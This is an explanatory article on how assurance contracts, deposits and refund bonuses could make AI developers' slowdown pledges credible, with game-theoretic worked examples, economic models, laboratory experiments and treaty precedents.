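# Assurance contracts, bonds and escrowed penalties for AI restraint pledges

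## Why a developer that wants to slow down may not do so alone

Assurance contracts, bonds and escrowed penalties are legal and financial tools that make promises easier to believe. A builder may post a bond that pays the client if the work stops halfway, and a crowdfunding campaign may take its backers' money only once enough of them have committed. The same tools could in principle help frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In 2026 many leaders and employees of these companies said publicly that AI development should slow down, or that the world should at least be able to slow it, and that slowing down first would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

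A restraint pledge is a promise to delay, limit or stop some AI development activity. A contract is an agreement that a court or an arbitrator will enforce against a party that breaks it. An assurance contract binds its signers only if a stated number of parties sign. A deposit, also called a bond, is money or another asset that a party puts up in advance and loses if it breaks its promise. In escrow, a third party holds these deposits and pays them out according to the contract's rules. According to public reporting up to early December 2026, no frontier developer has put a deposit behind a restraint pledge.

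### What developers said in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI systems able to do AI research could push capabilities ahead faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. The statement's page gives 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, put the number above 1,200 by 29 July.

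Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down and a third party's support when the time came. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government became involved.

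On 30 July, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, and the name has stuck. Everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks commercial, technological and strategic defeat. The article also listed pressures against a slowdown: the most expensive infrastructure investment in history, about 40 percent of the stock market tied to expectations about AI, and the fear in US companies and in Washington that slowing down would hand the lead to China.

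*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News ran in September, notes that the leading AI startups could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, but that competition has driven much of that progress. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading for stock market listings of possibly record size. Anthropic later took a small step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This is evidence that a company can manage some restraint alone, but it is a poor guide to how a year-long delay would affect it.

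Some critics doubt developers' motives for seeking regulation. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals for legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose fixed costs large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an early December Axios article, reports this objection and the lack of new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace. By then the companies had signed a voluntary White House accord, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

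### Five developers and a choice

A numerical example shows why a company might sincerely want a slowdown and still not begin one. Suppose five developers each choose either to pace, which means holding back capability work as a restraint pledge would require, or to race, which means continuing at full speed. Each developer that paces produces a benefit of 3 for each of the five, itself included, and bears a cost of 8.

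The benefit stands for a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt all five, and more time for safety research. The cost stands for lost customers and recruits, nervous investors and a weaker position against rivals. The units are arbitrary, and no one has measured the real quantities.

If k of the other four developers pace, a developer receives 3(k + 1) − 8 = 3k − 5 if it also paces and 3k if it races.

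| Other developers that pace | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 |

If all five developers race, each receives 0. If all five pace, each receives 7, so they all prefer a general slowdown to a general race. But a lone racer among four pacers receives 12, and a lone pacer among four racers receives −5. In every row, a developer receives 5 more by racing than by pacing, so racing is the better choice whatever its rivals do.

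Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. They call a game a prisoner's dilemma if every player has a dominant strategy but all of them would prefer mutual restraint to the result those strategies produce. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

A developer that paces gives up 8 units and creates 15 units of benefit, so the five developers gain as a group. But it keeps only 3 of those 15 units, less than it gave up. The other 12 go to its rivals, including any that are racing.

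If three developers pace and two keep racing, each pacing developer earns 1, slightly more than the 0 it would earn if all five raced, and each racing developer earns 9. Three is the smallest group whose members gain by pacing together, but each member would still earn 5 more by leaving.

Talk does not change any of this. Suppose all five chief executives announce that they will pace, and each believes the others. Each would still get 7 by pacing and 12 by racing. A penalty larger than 5 would change the choice. If a developer that broke its word lost 6, racing while the others paced would leave it with 12 − 6 = 6, which is less than the 7 it would get by keeping its promise.

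### The same developers in a stag hunt

In another version of the example, pacing still costs 8, but each developer gets a benefit of 15 only if all five pace. This fits a danger that any one developer could cause on its own, so pacing by four gives no protection if the fifth does not pace.

If all five pace, each again receives 15 − 8 = 7. If even one races, there is no benefit, so each developer that paced loses 8 and each that raced gets 0. A developer whose four rivals are all pacing earns 7 by joining them and 0 by racing. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, then, nobody gains by cheating on a complete slowdown. Yet a general race is also stable, because a developer that expects even one rival to race would lose 8 by pacing.

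This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, though each can catch a hare alone. Some writers call it a trust dilemma.

Pacing is worthwhile for a developer if the probability that all four rivals pace, multiplied by 15, is at least 8, so that probability must be at least 8/15, or about 53 percent. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to pace, each must be about 85 percent likely to do so. A developer that puts each rival at 80 percent, a fairly generous estimate for a competitor, will therefore race, even though it wants the slowdown and believes that each rival probably wants it too.

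The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, developers need confidence that the others will join, and a contract that binds nobody until all five have signed could provide much of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence does not help by itself, because a developer that is sure its rivals will hold back can count on the full payoff of 12 from racing. The signers also need a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, and somebody who can impose it.

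### Which game the real developers are in

The statements of 2026 do not settle which game developers are in, because "we cannot slow down alone" is true in both. A developer that slows down alone loses 5 in one game and 8 in the other. The games differ in what a company would do if all its rivals had already slowed down, and no frontier developer has yet faced that choice.

Developers' preferred remedies suggest different answers. Schulman's hope that companies would start on their own, with common knowledge as the first step, makes most sense in a stag hunt. So does a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who according to ABC News said that his company need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing AI safety. Amodei's later view, that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies, fits a prisoner's dilemma better. But Amodei (2026),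 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also holds that responsible conduct attracts recruits and sometimes customers, and that other companies then copy it. In the example, this implies that the cost of pacing is lower than it looks. If it fell below 3, a developer would gain by pacing even alone.

Outside the companies, people openly disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the term in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing heightens the risk of war and of losing control of the systems. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of a game-theoretic paper published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is more guarded. According to the summary, racing is not always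 a state's dominant strategy, but whether the conditions for a self-interested moratorium hold today is a separate question. These last two arguments concern governments, which weigh survival and military advantage, and a company's calculation may differ.

Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 deal with companies directly, and they show where the disagreement lies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated risk of catastrophe by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the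 odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is about 8.3 percent. If the three labs decided together, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percent.

That gap has two causes. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, much as each developer in the example keeps 3 of the 15 units it creates. Most of the gap, however, comes from the prize, which a lab can take from its rivals by speeding up. If all the labs slowed to the pace that is best for them jointly, each would gain by speeding up again, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold in the model. The model's numbers are less reliable than this logic, because Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend an assumed 50 percent of their computing power on research, and that choice largely determines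 how much the prize matters.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can adjust their speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, and when the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on how the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is, compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

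Between the cutoffs, the game resembles a stag hunt. Both firms racing and both firms pacing are stable outcomes. Both firms prefer the second, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one worked case, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that paced until its rival caught up and then resumed racing earned 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing throughout. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never does.

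The firms in this model can also punish each other without any deposit. Each paces as long as the other does and races permanently once the other stops. In the middle range, that threat can be enough to keep both pacing. The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress for long, because it can then build a lead before its rival responds.

Below the lower cutoff, neither of the two games applies, because both firms earn more from racing together than from pacing together and so have no reason to sign a restraint contract. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs Deadlock, and it also appears in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round of that game, two players receive 2 each if both choose the unsafe action and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Over the whole race, each can expect 59 if both play safe, and 68 times the chance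 of escaping the accumulated risk if both play unsafe. Mutual safety is the better outcome only when the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13 percent.

Much therefore depends on how likely each developer thinks a disaster is and how much of the damage it would bear itself. Two companies with the same costs and rivals can honestly believe they are playing different games.

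## Assurance contracts: pledges that bind only when enough rivals join

An assurance contract lets a developer promise restraint without the risk of being bound alone, because the promise takes effect only when a stated number of developers, the threshold, have made it too.

The organiser of an assurance contract first publishes its terms, which state what signers must do and for how long, whose signatures count, how many are needed, and when signing closes. Developers then sign, but their signatures don't bind them yet. If the organiser counts enough signatures on the closing date, the pledge binds every signer at the same moment. Otherwise it lapses and no one is bound.

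Crowdfunding campaigns work in much the same way, except that a backer is done after paying, while a developer would have to keep pacing its development for months after the pledge took effect and would have a reason to cheat throughout. To see what the threshold can do by itself, we set aside penalties for breach and assume for now that every signer obeys an active pledge.

### Origins in the theory of public goods

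A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Street lighting is the usual example, and a slower AI race would be a public good for the developers in it. Economists usually expect people to leave the paying to others, but by the 1970s they were already debating whether people do. *Free Ride, Free Revelation, or Golden Rule?* (Brubaker, 1975) is an early contribution to that debate.

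The philosopher David Schmidtz named the assurance contract and described it as a kind of money-back guarantee. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, an essay on his work, sets out the two reasons he saw for not contributing. One person may expect others to pay enough anyway and decide to enjoy the good for free, which is the free-rider problem. Another may expect the project to fail for lack of funds and not want to waste her money, which is the assurance problem. The first person's situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma of the earlier example, and the second's resembles the stag hunt.

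A refund helps someone who fears wasting her money on a good that never gets funded. It helps with a free rider only if his contribution is decisive, meaning that the good won't be provided without it.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) works out the mathematics of funding a streetlight. Each resident offers any sum, and the light is installed if the offers cover its cost. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two residents values it at 0.6. If each offers 0.5, the light is installed and each gains 0.1. Neither has any reason to offer more, and if either offered less, they would lose the light.

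But it is also stable for both residents to offer nothing, because neither would gain by paying the whole cost of 1 for a light worth 0.6 to them. Game theorists call any such stable combination of choices an equilibrium, and the refund alone does not remove the equilibrium in which the street stays dark.

Bagnoli and Lipman ruled out the outcome in which the light isn't built by assuming more about the residents. They assumed that nobody offers more than the light is worth to them, even by mistake, and that everyone allows for a small chance that others will make some smaller mistake. If a resident's neighbour will never offer more than 0.6, an offer below 0.4 can never get the light built, and the resident loses nothing by offering at least 0.4 if the neighbour offers too little. When both residents reason this way, the light is built in every remaining outcome.

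The result also assumes that every resident knows how much the light is worth to every other resident. Bagnoli and Lipman call this a very strong assumption and expect that without it people might contribute too little, each offering less in the hope that the others will make up the difference. Frontier developers know far less than this about one another's finances, technical position and fear of a disaster.

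A single round of offers can fail when a group must also decide how much to buy, as developers must when a pledge could be short or long. Suppose two residents can buy one light for 1 or two for 2.3 in total, and each values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. Two lights are best for the pair. But to raise 2.3 in a single round, at least one resident must offer more than 1, and that resident can cut the offer by 1, lose only the second light, and come out 0.3 ahead. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for one light at a time and stopping at the first round that falls short. By the same logic, developers that wanted a year's delay might do better to sign up for it in stages, each with its own threshold, than to bid on the whole length at once.

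### A threshold of five

In the running example, a developer that paces gives up 8 and provides a benefit of 3 to each of the five developers, including itself, so without a contract each does better by racing.

Suppose the five developers can sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. If a developer's four rivals have signed, it gets 7 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal voids the contract and everyone races. If any rival has refused, the developer gets 0 either way. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and sometimes better. The prisoner's dilemma arose because a developer could collect 12 by racing while the other four paced. The contract removes that option because it never binds four developers to pace without the fifth.

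The effect on the stag hunt is just as large. Without the contract, a developer that puts each rival's chance of pacing at 80 percent expects all four to pace only about 41 percent of the time, so pacing is worth 0.41 × 15 − 8, or roughly −1.9. Under the contract, it gets 7 with a probability of 41 percent and 0 otherwise, which is worth about 2.9. The developer can therefore expect to gain from signing if it thinks there is some chance that all four rivals will sign, even if it isn't confident that they will.

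But "nobody signs" is still an equilibrium. If the other four developers won't sign, the fifth has no positive reason to, because its signature would change nothing. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, points out that a contract that needs everyone to sign has both a good and a bad equilibrium, and proposes paying signers a bonus if the contract fails.

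In theory the bad equilibrium is fragile, because a developer does better to sign if it sees even a remote chance that the other four will. In practice, signing usually takes lawyers and management time, and it signals to investors and recruits that the company is willing to slow down. If signing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5 in the units of the example, the developer will sign only if it puts the chance of all four others signing above 0.5/7, or about 7 percent. A company that regards the whole exercise as a publicity stunt might put the chance even lower than that.

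Signing in sequence can help. Suppose that the developers decide in public, one after another, and cannot change their minds. Once four have signed, the fifth will sign, because it gets 7 instead of 0. The fourth can foresee this and signs as well, and so on back to the first. No developer has to trust another's goodwill, but each must be sure that the later ones prefer a general slowdown.

That condition is the weak point of unanimity. Suppose one developer's cost of pacing is 16 instead of 8, perhaps because it is behind and would lose its investors in a pause. With all five pacing, it would get 15 − 16 = −1, so it will not sign, and the other four, who would all gain from a pledge, get nothing. A developer that is willing to sign can also pretend that its cost is too high and demand concessions for its signature.

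### Lower thresholds

A threshold below five takes away the single holdout's veto, but it also makes room for free riders.

With a threshold of three, each of the three signers gets 1 and each of the two developers outside gets 9, as before. No signer wants to leave, because that would void the contract and leave it with 0 instead of 1. Neither outsider wants to join, because a fourth signer would get 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, less than the 9 it gets outside. If four or five signed, each of them would gain by withdrawing, since the contract would still stand without it. So if the pledge takes effect at all, it has exactly three signers.

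A pledge needs at least three signers to be worth joining, since two signers would each lose 2. In general, if each pacing developer gives b to everyone, including itself, and gives up c, a group of k signers gains when kb is greater than c. Here b is 3 and c is 8, so k must be at least 3.

| Threshold | Signers if the pledge takes effect | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
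|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | – | 35 |

With a threshold of three, each of the five developers wants the pledge to take effect but would rather not sign it. There are ten possible groups of three signers, and the contract does not specify which one. If developers decide publicly and in turn, the first two will decline because they know the last three must then sign or the pledge fails. The advantage therefore goes to whoever can refuse first and be believed. If there is no fixed order, each developer has a reason to wait.

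The outcome is worse when developers decide in secret. Suppose that the five cannot agree on who stays out and each signs with the same probability. The only probability above zero at which no developer would gain by changing its choice is about 22 percent, and the chance that at least three sign is then only about 7 percent. With a threshold of four, each signs with a probability of about 76 percent, and the chance that at least four sign is about 66 percent. A signature is far more likely to be decisive when four must sign, and a decisive signature is worth 4 instead of 1, so developers have much less reason to stay out and hope that enough others sign.

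The organiser has to weigh this against the chance that some developer will never sign on any terms. Suppose that each of the five has an independent 90 percent chance of being willing, and that the pledge always takes effect if enough developers are willing. All five are willing 59 percent of the time, at least four 92 percent of the time, and at least three 99 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities by the totals in the table gives an expected gain for the group of about 20.7 at a threshold of five, 25.7 at four and 20.8 at three. A threshold of four is best here because the pledge can still take effect if one developer refuses, and it leaves only one free rider.

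If the organiser knows which developer is unwilling, it can write a contract that takes effect only when four other, named developers have signed. This works better than counting signatures because each of the four is indispensable. None can hope to be the one left outside, so each signs for the same reason as under unanimity. The risk is that the organiser names a developer that will never agree, in which case the contract never takes effect.

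Another way is to let the developers choose the threshold. In a binary conditional contribution mechanism, each developer states the smallest number of participants, itself included, with which it would take part, and the pledge binds the largest group whose conditions are all met. Suppose four developers name 3, 4, 4 and 5, and a fifth refuses. A group of four fails because one of them insists on five, and a group of three fails because only one developer would accept so few. If the developer that named 5 sees this and lowers its number to 4, the pledge takes effect with four signers, and each gets a payoff of 4 instead of nothing. The mechanism needs several rounds to be of much use, but the developers do not have to know at the start who will refuse.

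### What happens in the laboratory

In the late 1980s, Schmidtz and two economists, Mark Isaac and James Walker, studied the assurance problem in laboratory experiments. Later experiments have found larger contributions under a money-back guarantee than under an open-ended appeal for donations. In most of that work people contribute money towards a fixed cost, whereas a restraint pledge is closer to a game in which people decide whether to be bound and those who stay out still benefit.

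Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl ran a game of this kind at the University of Amsterdam, reported in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Groups of four played 20 rounds together. In each round, every player had 20 points to keep or put into a common fund, which paid each player 0.4 points (0.65 in another version) for every point in it. Before deciding, players could volunteer to commit all their points to the fund. Volunteers learned how many others had volunteered and then voted, and the commitment took effect only if all of them approved it. They then shared a 2-point fee for running it. The computer enforced the commitment, so the players, like the signers in the example, could not cheat.

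In the 0.4 version, three is again the smallest group worth joining. Three members get about 23.3 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributes, while the outsider gets 44. In the 0.65 version, two members are enough. If players care only about their points, theory predicts groups of exactly the minimum size, with the rest free-riding. It also allows for an outcome in which no group forms, however many volunteer.

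Players did neither of these things consistently. A commitment took effect in 43 percent of rounds in the 0.4 version and 61 percent in the 0.65 version, and about three quarters of those commitments covered all four players. Groups improved with practice, and 70 to 100 percent of them had a commitment in place by the final rounds.

Kosfeld and colleagues explain this by a dislike of unfairness. Volunteers often voted down a group of three that would have paid them more than no group, apparently because the fourth player would have earned so much more. The dislike need not be very strong. In the 0.4 version, a volunteer who counts each point of the average gap by which they trail the other players as a loss of 0.48 points would already prefer no group. The refusals could help cooperation, because a player who expects a group of three to fail has a reason to join and make it four, but they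 also blocked profitable agreements.

The same thing could happen among developers. A chief executive might agree that a three-company pledge leaves each signer 1 better off and still refuse to sign while two rivals collected 9. Companies answer to shareholders and may care less about fairness than students do, but a board might object for a more practical reason that the one-round example leaves out. A rival that gains money and talent now is a threat later.

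The success of groups of four does not carry over to larger ones. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated the experiment with 308 students in groups of 4, 8 and 12. They adjusted the payoffs so that a commitment covering a given share of the group was equally profitable at every size, and covering half the group was always enough to make it worthwhile. Any difference in results therefore came from group size alone.

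| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a commitment took effect | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Cases in which everyone volunteered, among rounds with any volunteers | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval rate when at least 75% but not all volunteered | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |

Opinions about unfairness were much the same in small and large groups. Most players were willing to go ahead without the last few, but around 20 percent always voted no if anyone stayed out. When everyone had volunteered, those same players voted yes at least 96 percent of the time. If every volunteer must agree, one such player is enough to stop a nearly complete pledge. Larger groups were more likely to include one, with at least one present in 42 percent of groups of four, 77 percent of groups of eight and 90 percent of groups of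 twelve.

Players who stayed out were also less likely to change their minds in larger groups. After a nearly complete pledge failed, players who had not volunteered did so in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four, and 28 percent of the time in groups of eight and twelve.

Five frontier developers would be close to the small end of this range, where commitments did sometimes form. If one in five companies held the all-or-nothing view, a group of five would include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. A pledge that also had to include the leading Chinese developers could easily need eight or more signatures.

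Two differences limit the comparison. First, the players could not talk, whereas a handful of chief executives can bargain over terms for months. Second, volunteers in both experiments voted after seeing who had come forward, whereas an assurance contract fixes its threshold beforehand. A developer that signs a contract with a threshold of four has agreed to proceed without the fifth and cannot later veto the pledge as unfair, though it could still refuse to sign for that reason. Relaxing the voting rule may not help either. In a similar game where volunteers decided by plurality instead of unanimity, a larger share of proposed commitments passed, but players proposed far fewer, and average contributions hardly changed.

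### Thresholds in treaties

Governments have long used a version of the assurance contract. Most multilateral treaties contain an entry-into-force clause, which sets how many countries, and sometimes which ones, must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. Three treaties show how much the wording of that clause can matter.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 16 set it to take effect on 1 January 1989 if, by then, at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of those chemicals. If the clause had only counted countries, eleven minor users could have brought the treaty into force with almost no effect on the ozone layer. Enough parties ratified in time, and the treaty took effect on schedule, a little over fifteen months after governments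 adopted it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, though the threshold doesn't fully explain this, because the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, had a similar double test for taking effect. At least 55 countries had to ratify, and they had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Russia accounted for about 17 percent. The remaining industrialised countries could reach only about 47 percent, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified in November 2004, some months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and many observers connected the two. The protocol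 took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

Kyoto's threshold could still be met if one large party refused to join, but not if two did, so the second-largest party could demand concessions for joining. The American refusal also seems to have made other governments less committed. Kosfeld and colleagues cite the Australian environment minister, Robert Hill, who in 2001 doubted that the protocol could succeed without the United States, and a Dutch government advisory council that in 2006 gave American absence as a reason not to stick too tightly to the Kyoto criteria. Australia did not ratify until 2007.

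The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, takes effect only after 44 listed states have all ratified it. The list consists of states that took part in the negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors, so it includes every state then thought able to build a bomb. This rule ensured that no nuclear-armed state would be bound while a rival was free, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. India, which objected to the clause during the negotiations, never signed, and neither did Pakistan or North Korea. The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 missing, and the treaty has still not taken effect.

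The test ban has still had some influence. In the 25 years after the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998, North Korea was the only state known to have set off a nuclear test explosion. Most other nuclear states had their own reasons to stop, including the ability to check their weapons by computer simulation, so the record does not prove that a pledge not yet in force can restrain states as well as a binding one. But it does weaken the idea that a missed threshold must send everyone back to racing, as it does in the example.

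A frontier developers' pledge could borrow from all three. Small companies could easily meet a required number of signatures, but the pledge would mean little if the largest stayed out. A required share of the computing power used for training, or of spending on it, would come closer to Montreal's two thirds of consumption, if outsiders could agree on the figures. Requiring named companies to join gives the strongest protection against rivals that keep racing, but also carries the greatest risk of stalemate. As Russia's example shows, an organiser should work out in advance which companies would become indispensable if the one most likely to refuse did so.

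Treaties are imperfect evidence of how contracts between companies would work. A government can usually withdraw with notice, as Canada did from Kyoto in 2011, and no court can make it stay. Countries also tend to ratify treaties that require what they were already inclined to do. But like AI developers, countries can see who has joined before deciding, and would often prefer that others go first.

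### A pledge that reached its number

The Free State Project is a rare assurance contract that asked private people for something more demanding than money. Jason Sorens, then a doctoral student in political science, proposed it in 2001. Supporters of small government would promise to move to a single American state, where their votes would count for more, once 20,000 people had made the same promise. They would then have five years to move. Participants chose New Hampshire by vote in 2003.

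The threshold helped the project collect signatures, because signers had no obligation to move until it was reached, and few people would want to uproot their families to join a movement of a few hundred. Even so, the project did not reach 20,000 signatures until February 2016, by which time some 2,000 supporters had already moved.

By 2022, a year after the five-year deadline, only about 6,000 participants had moved to New Hampshire, less than a third of the number that triggered the pledge. Signers lost nothing by staying home. Some had signed more than a decade before the pledge came due, and their jobs and families had changed in the meantime.

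A company has a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect, and a few signers are easier to watch than 20,000. But keeping the promise would cost much more, and the cost would come just when cheating was most profitable because a rival was out of the race.

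## Dominant assurance contracts: paying signers if the pledge fails

A dominant assurance contract is meant to prevent the outcome in which nobody signs. If the pledge misses its threshold, a sponsor pays a refund bonus to every developer that signed.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok published the design in 1998, before crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter existed. He explains the idea as a Kickstarter contract with refund bonuses in *Better Crowdfunding* (2021), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes.

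### Tabarrok's design

Tabarrok imagines an entrepreneur who could build something that benefits everyone nearby, such as a flood dike. She offers each of N residents the same contract. If fewer than K accept, she pays F to each one who did. If K or more accept, each of them pays her S and she builds the dike, which costs her C and is worth V to every resident. Residents who decline pay nothing and receive no payment, but they still benefit from the dike if she builds it.

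Suppose she sets K equal to N, so that everyone must accept, and sets S slightly below V. If all the other residents accept, the dike is built only if the last one does too, and he gets V − S by accepting and nothing by refusing. If at least one other resident refuses, she won't build the dike whatever he does, so he gets F by accepting and nothing by refusing. Accepting is better in both cases, and he doesn't have to guess what the others will do. The same is true of every resident, so all accept and the entrepreneur never pays F. She collects almost NV, so she profits from offering the contract whenever the dike is worth more to the residents than it costs her.

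If the price S were above V, residents would want the dike contract to fail so they could collect the bonus. Exactly K − 1 people, one too few, would then accept in equilibrium, and the entrepreneur would owe each of them a bonus.

A promised payment can change what people do even if nobody ever receives it. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance. Savers who know they will get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it, so the insurer does not have to pay.

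In the running example, with a threshold of five and a refund bonus of r, each developer faces this choice:

| What the other four do | Signing earns | Refusing earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four sign | 7 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | r | 0 |

Without the bonus, every combination of three or fewer signers is stable, because no developer can change the result alone. There are 26 such combinations, and only one stable outcome in which the pledge succeeds. Any positive bonus makes all 26 unstable, because each developer that hasn't signed would rather sign and collect it.

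In theory the bonus only has to exceed the cost of signing, which was 0.5 in the earlier example. A developer offered more than that signs even if it is sure the pledge will fail.

### What the bonus does at a threshold of three

With a threshold of three, the bonus still rules out the outcome where nobody signs. A developer that expects at most one other signature earns r by signing, and one that expects exactly two earns 1 by completing the group. But the bonus gives nobody a reason to join once three have signed, so it leaves two free riders and doesn't determine which two.

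Paying signers if the pledge fails makes coordination easier when developers decide in secret. If each developer signs with the same probability, a bonus of 1 raises that probability from about 22 to 39 percent, and the chance of reaching the threshold from about 7 to 30 percent. With a threshold of four, where signing was already attractive, the bonus raises the chance of success only from 66 to 70 percent.

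A bonus of 1 also equals what each signer earns when a pledge succeeds with exactly three signers. If the bonus were any larger, the signers would prefer the pledge to fall one signer short.

### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

In Tabarrok's model, residents can only accept or refuse. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas 2014) lets people choose how much to offer and makes the bonus proportional to the offer.

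In the streetlight example from the previous section, the light costs 1 and each of two residents values it at 0.6. Suppose a sponsor promises to pay each resident a bonus of 20 percent of their offer if the total falls short. It is then no longer stable for both to offer nothing, because either one could offer 0.9 instead and collect a bonus of 0.18. If each offers 0.5, each gains 0.1 from the light, and neither can do better by offering slightly less, since the bonus would be at most 0.1. But if one offers 0.55 and the other 0.45, the first gains only 0.05 from the light and could get almost 0.11 by offering slightly less, so only the equal split is stable. In general, the right bonus rate leads people to pay in proportion to what the good is worth to them, which economists call Lindahl prices.

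If the rate were above 20 percent, no split would be stable, because at least one resident would always prefer the bonus to the light. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), the first laboratory study of the mechanism, gives the general condition that the total bonuses offered must not exceed the net value of the good.

A similar limit applies to the five developers if they can make side deals. A complete pledge is worth 35 to them together, and a failed one pays at most four bonuses of r. If r is above 8.75, they do better as a group by having one developer refuse and sharing the bonuses.

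### Laboratory results

Participants in the 2017 experiment responded to the bonus roughly as the theory predicts, but with systematic errors. Writers disagree about whether the bonuses in the experiment increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok reports that they did in his essay *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017). Liu, Li and Swallow (2020), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, find no significant improvement except in some special conditions and periods.

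Later results are stronger. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) ran two-minute online campaigns with groups of ten students, each campaign needing 300 experimental dollars. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student and about 600 to the group on average. Students knew only their own value. They could pledge as often as they liked and watched the total rise. Some campaigns offered no bonus, some a 20 percent bonus on every pledge, and some a 20 percent bonus only on pledges in the first minute.

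| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86.2 | 29.0 | 49.8 |
| Average bonus paid per campaign | – | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| Organiser's average return, if the project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |

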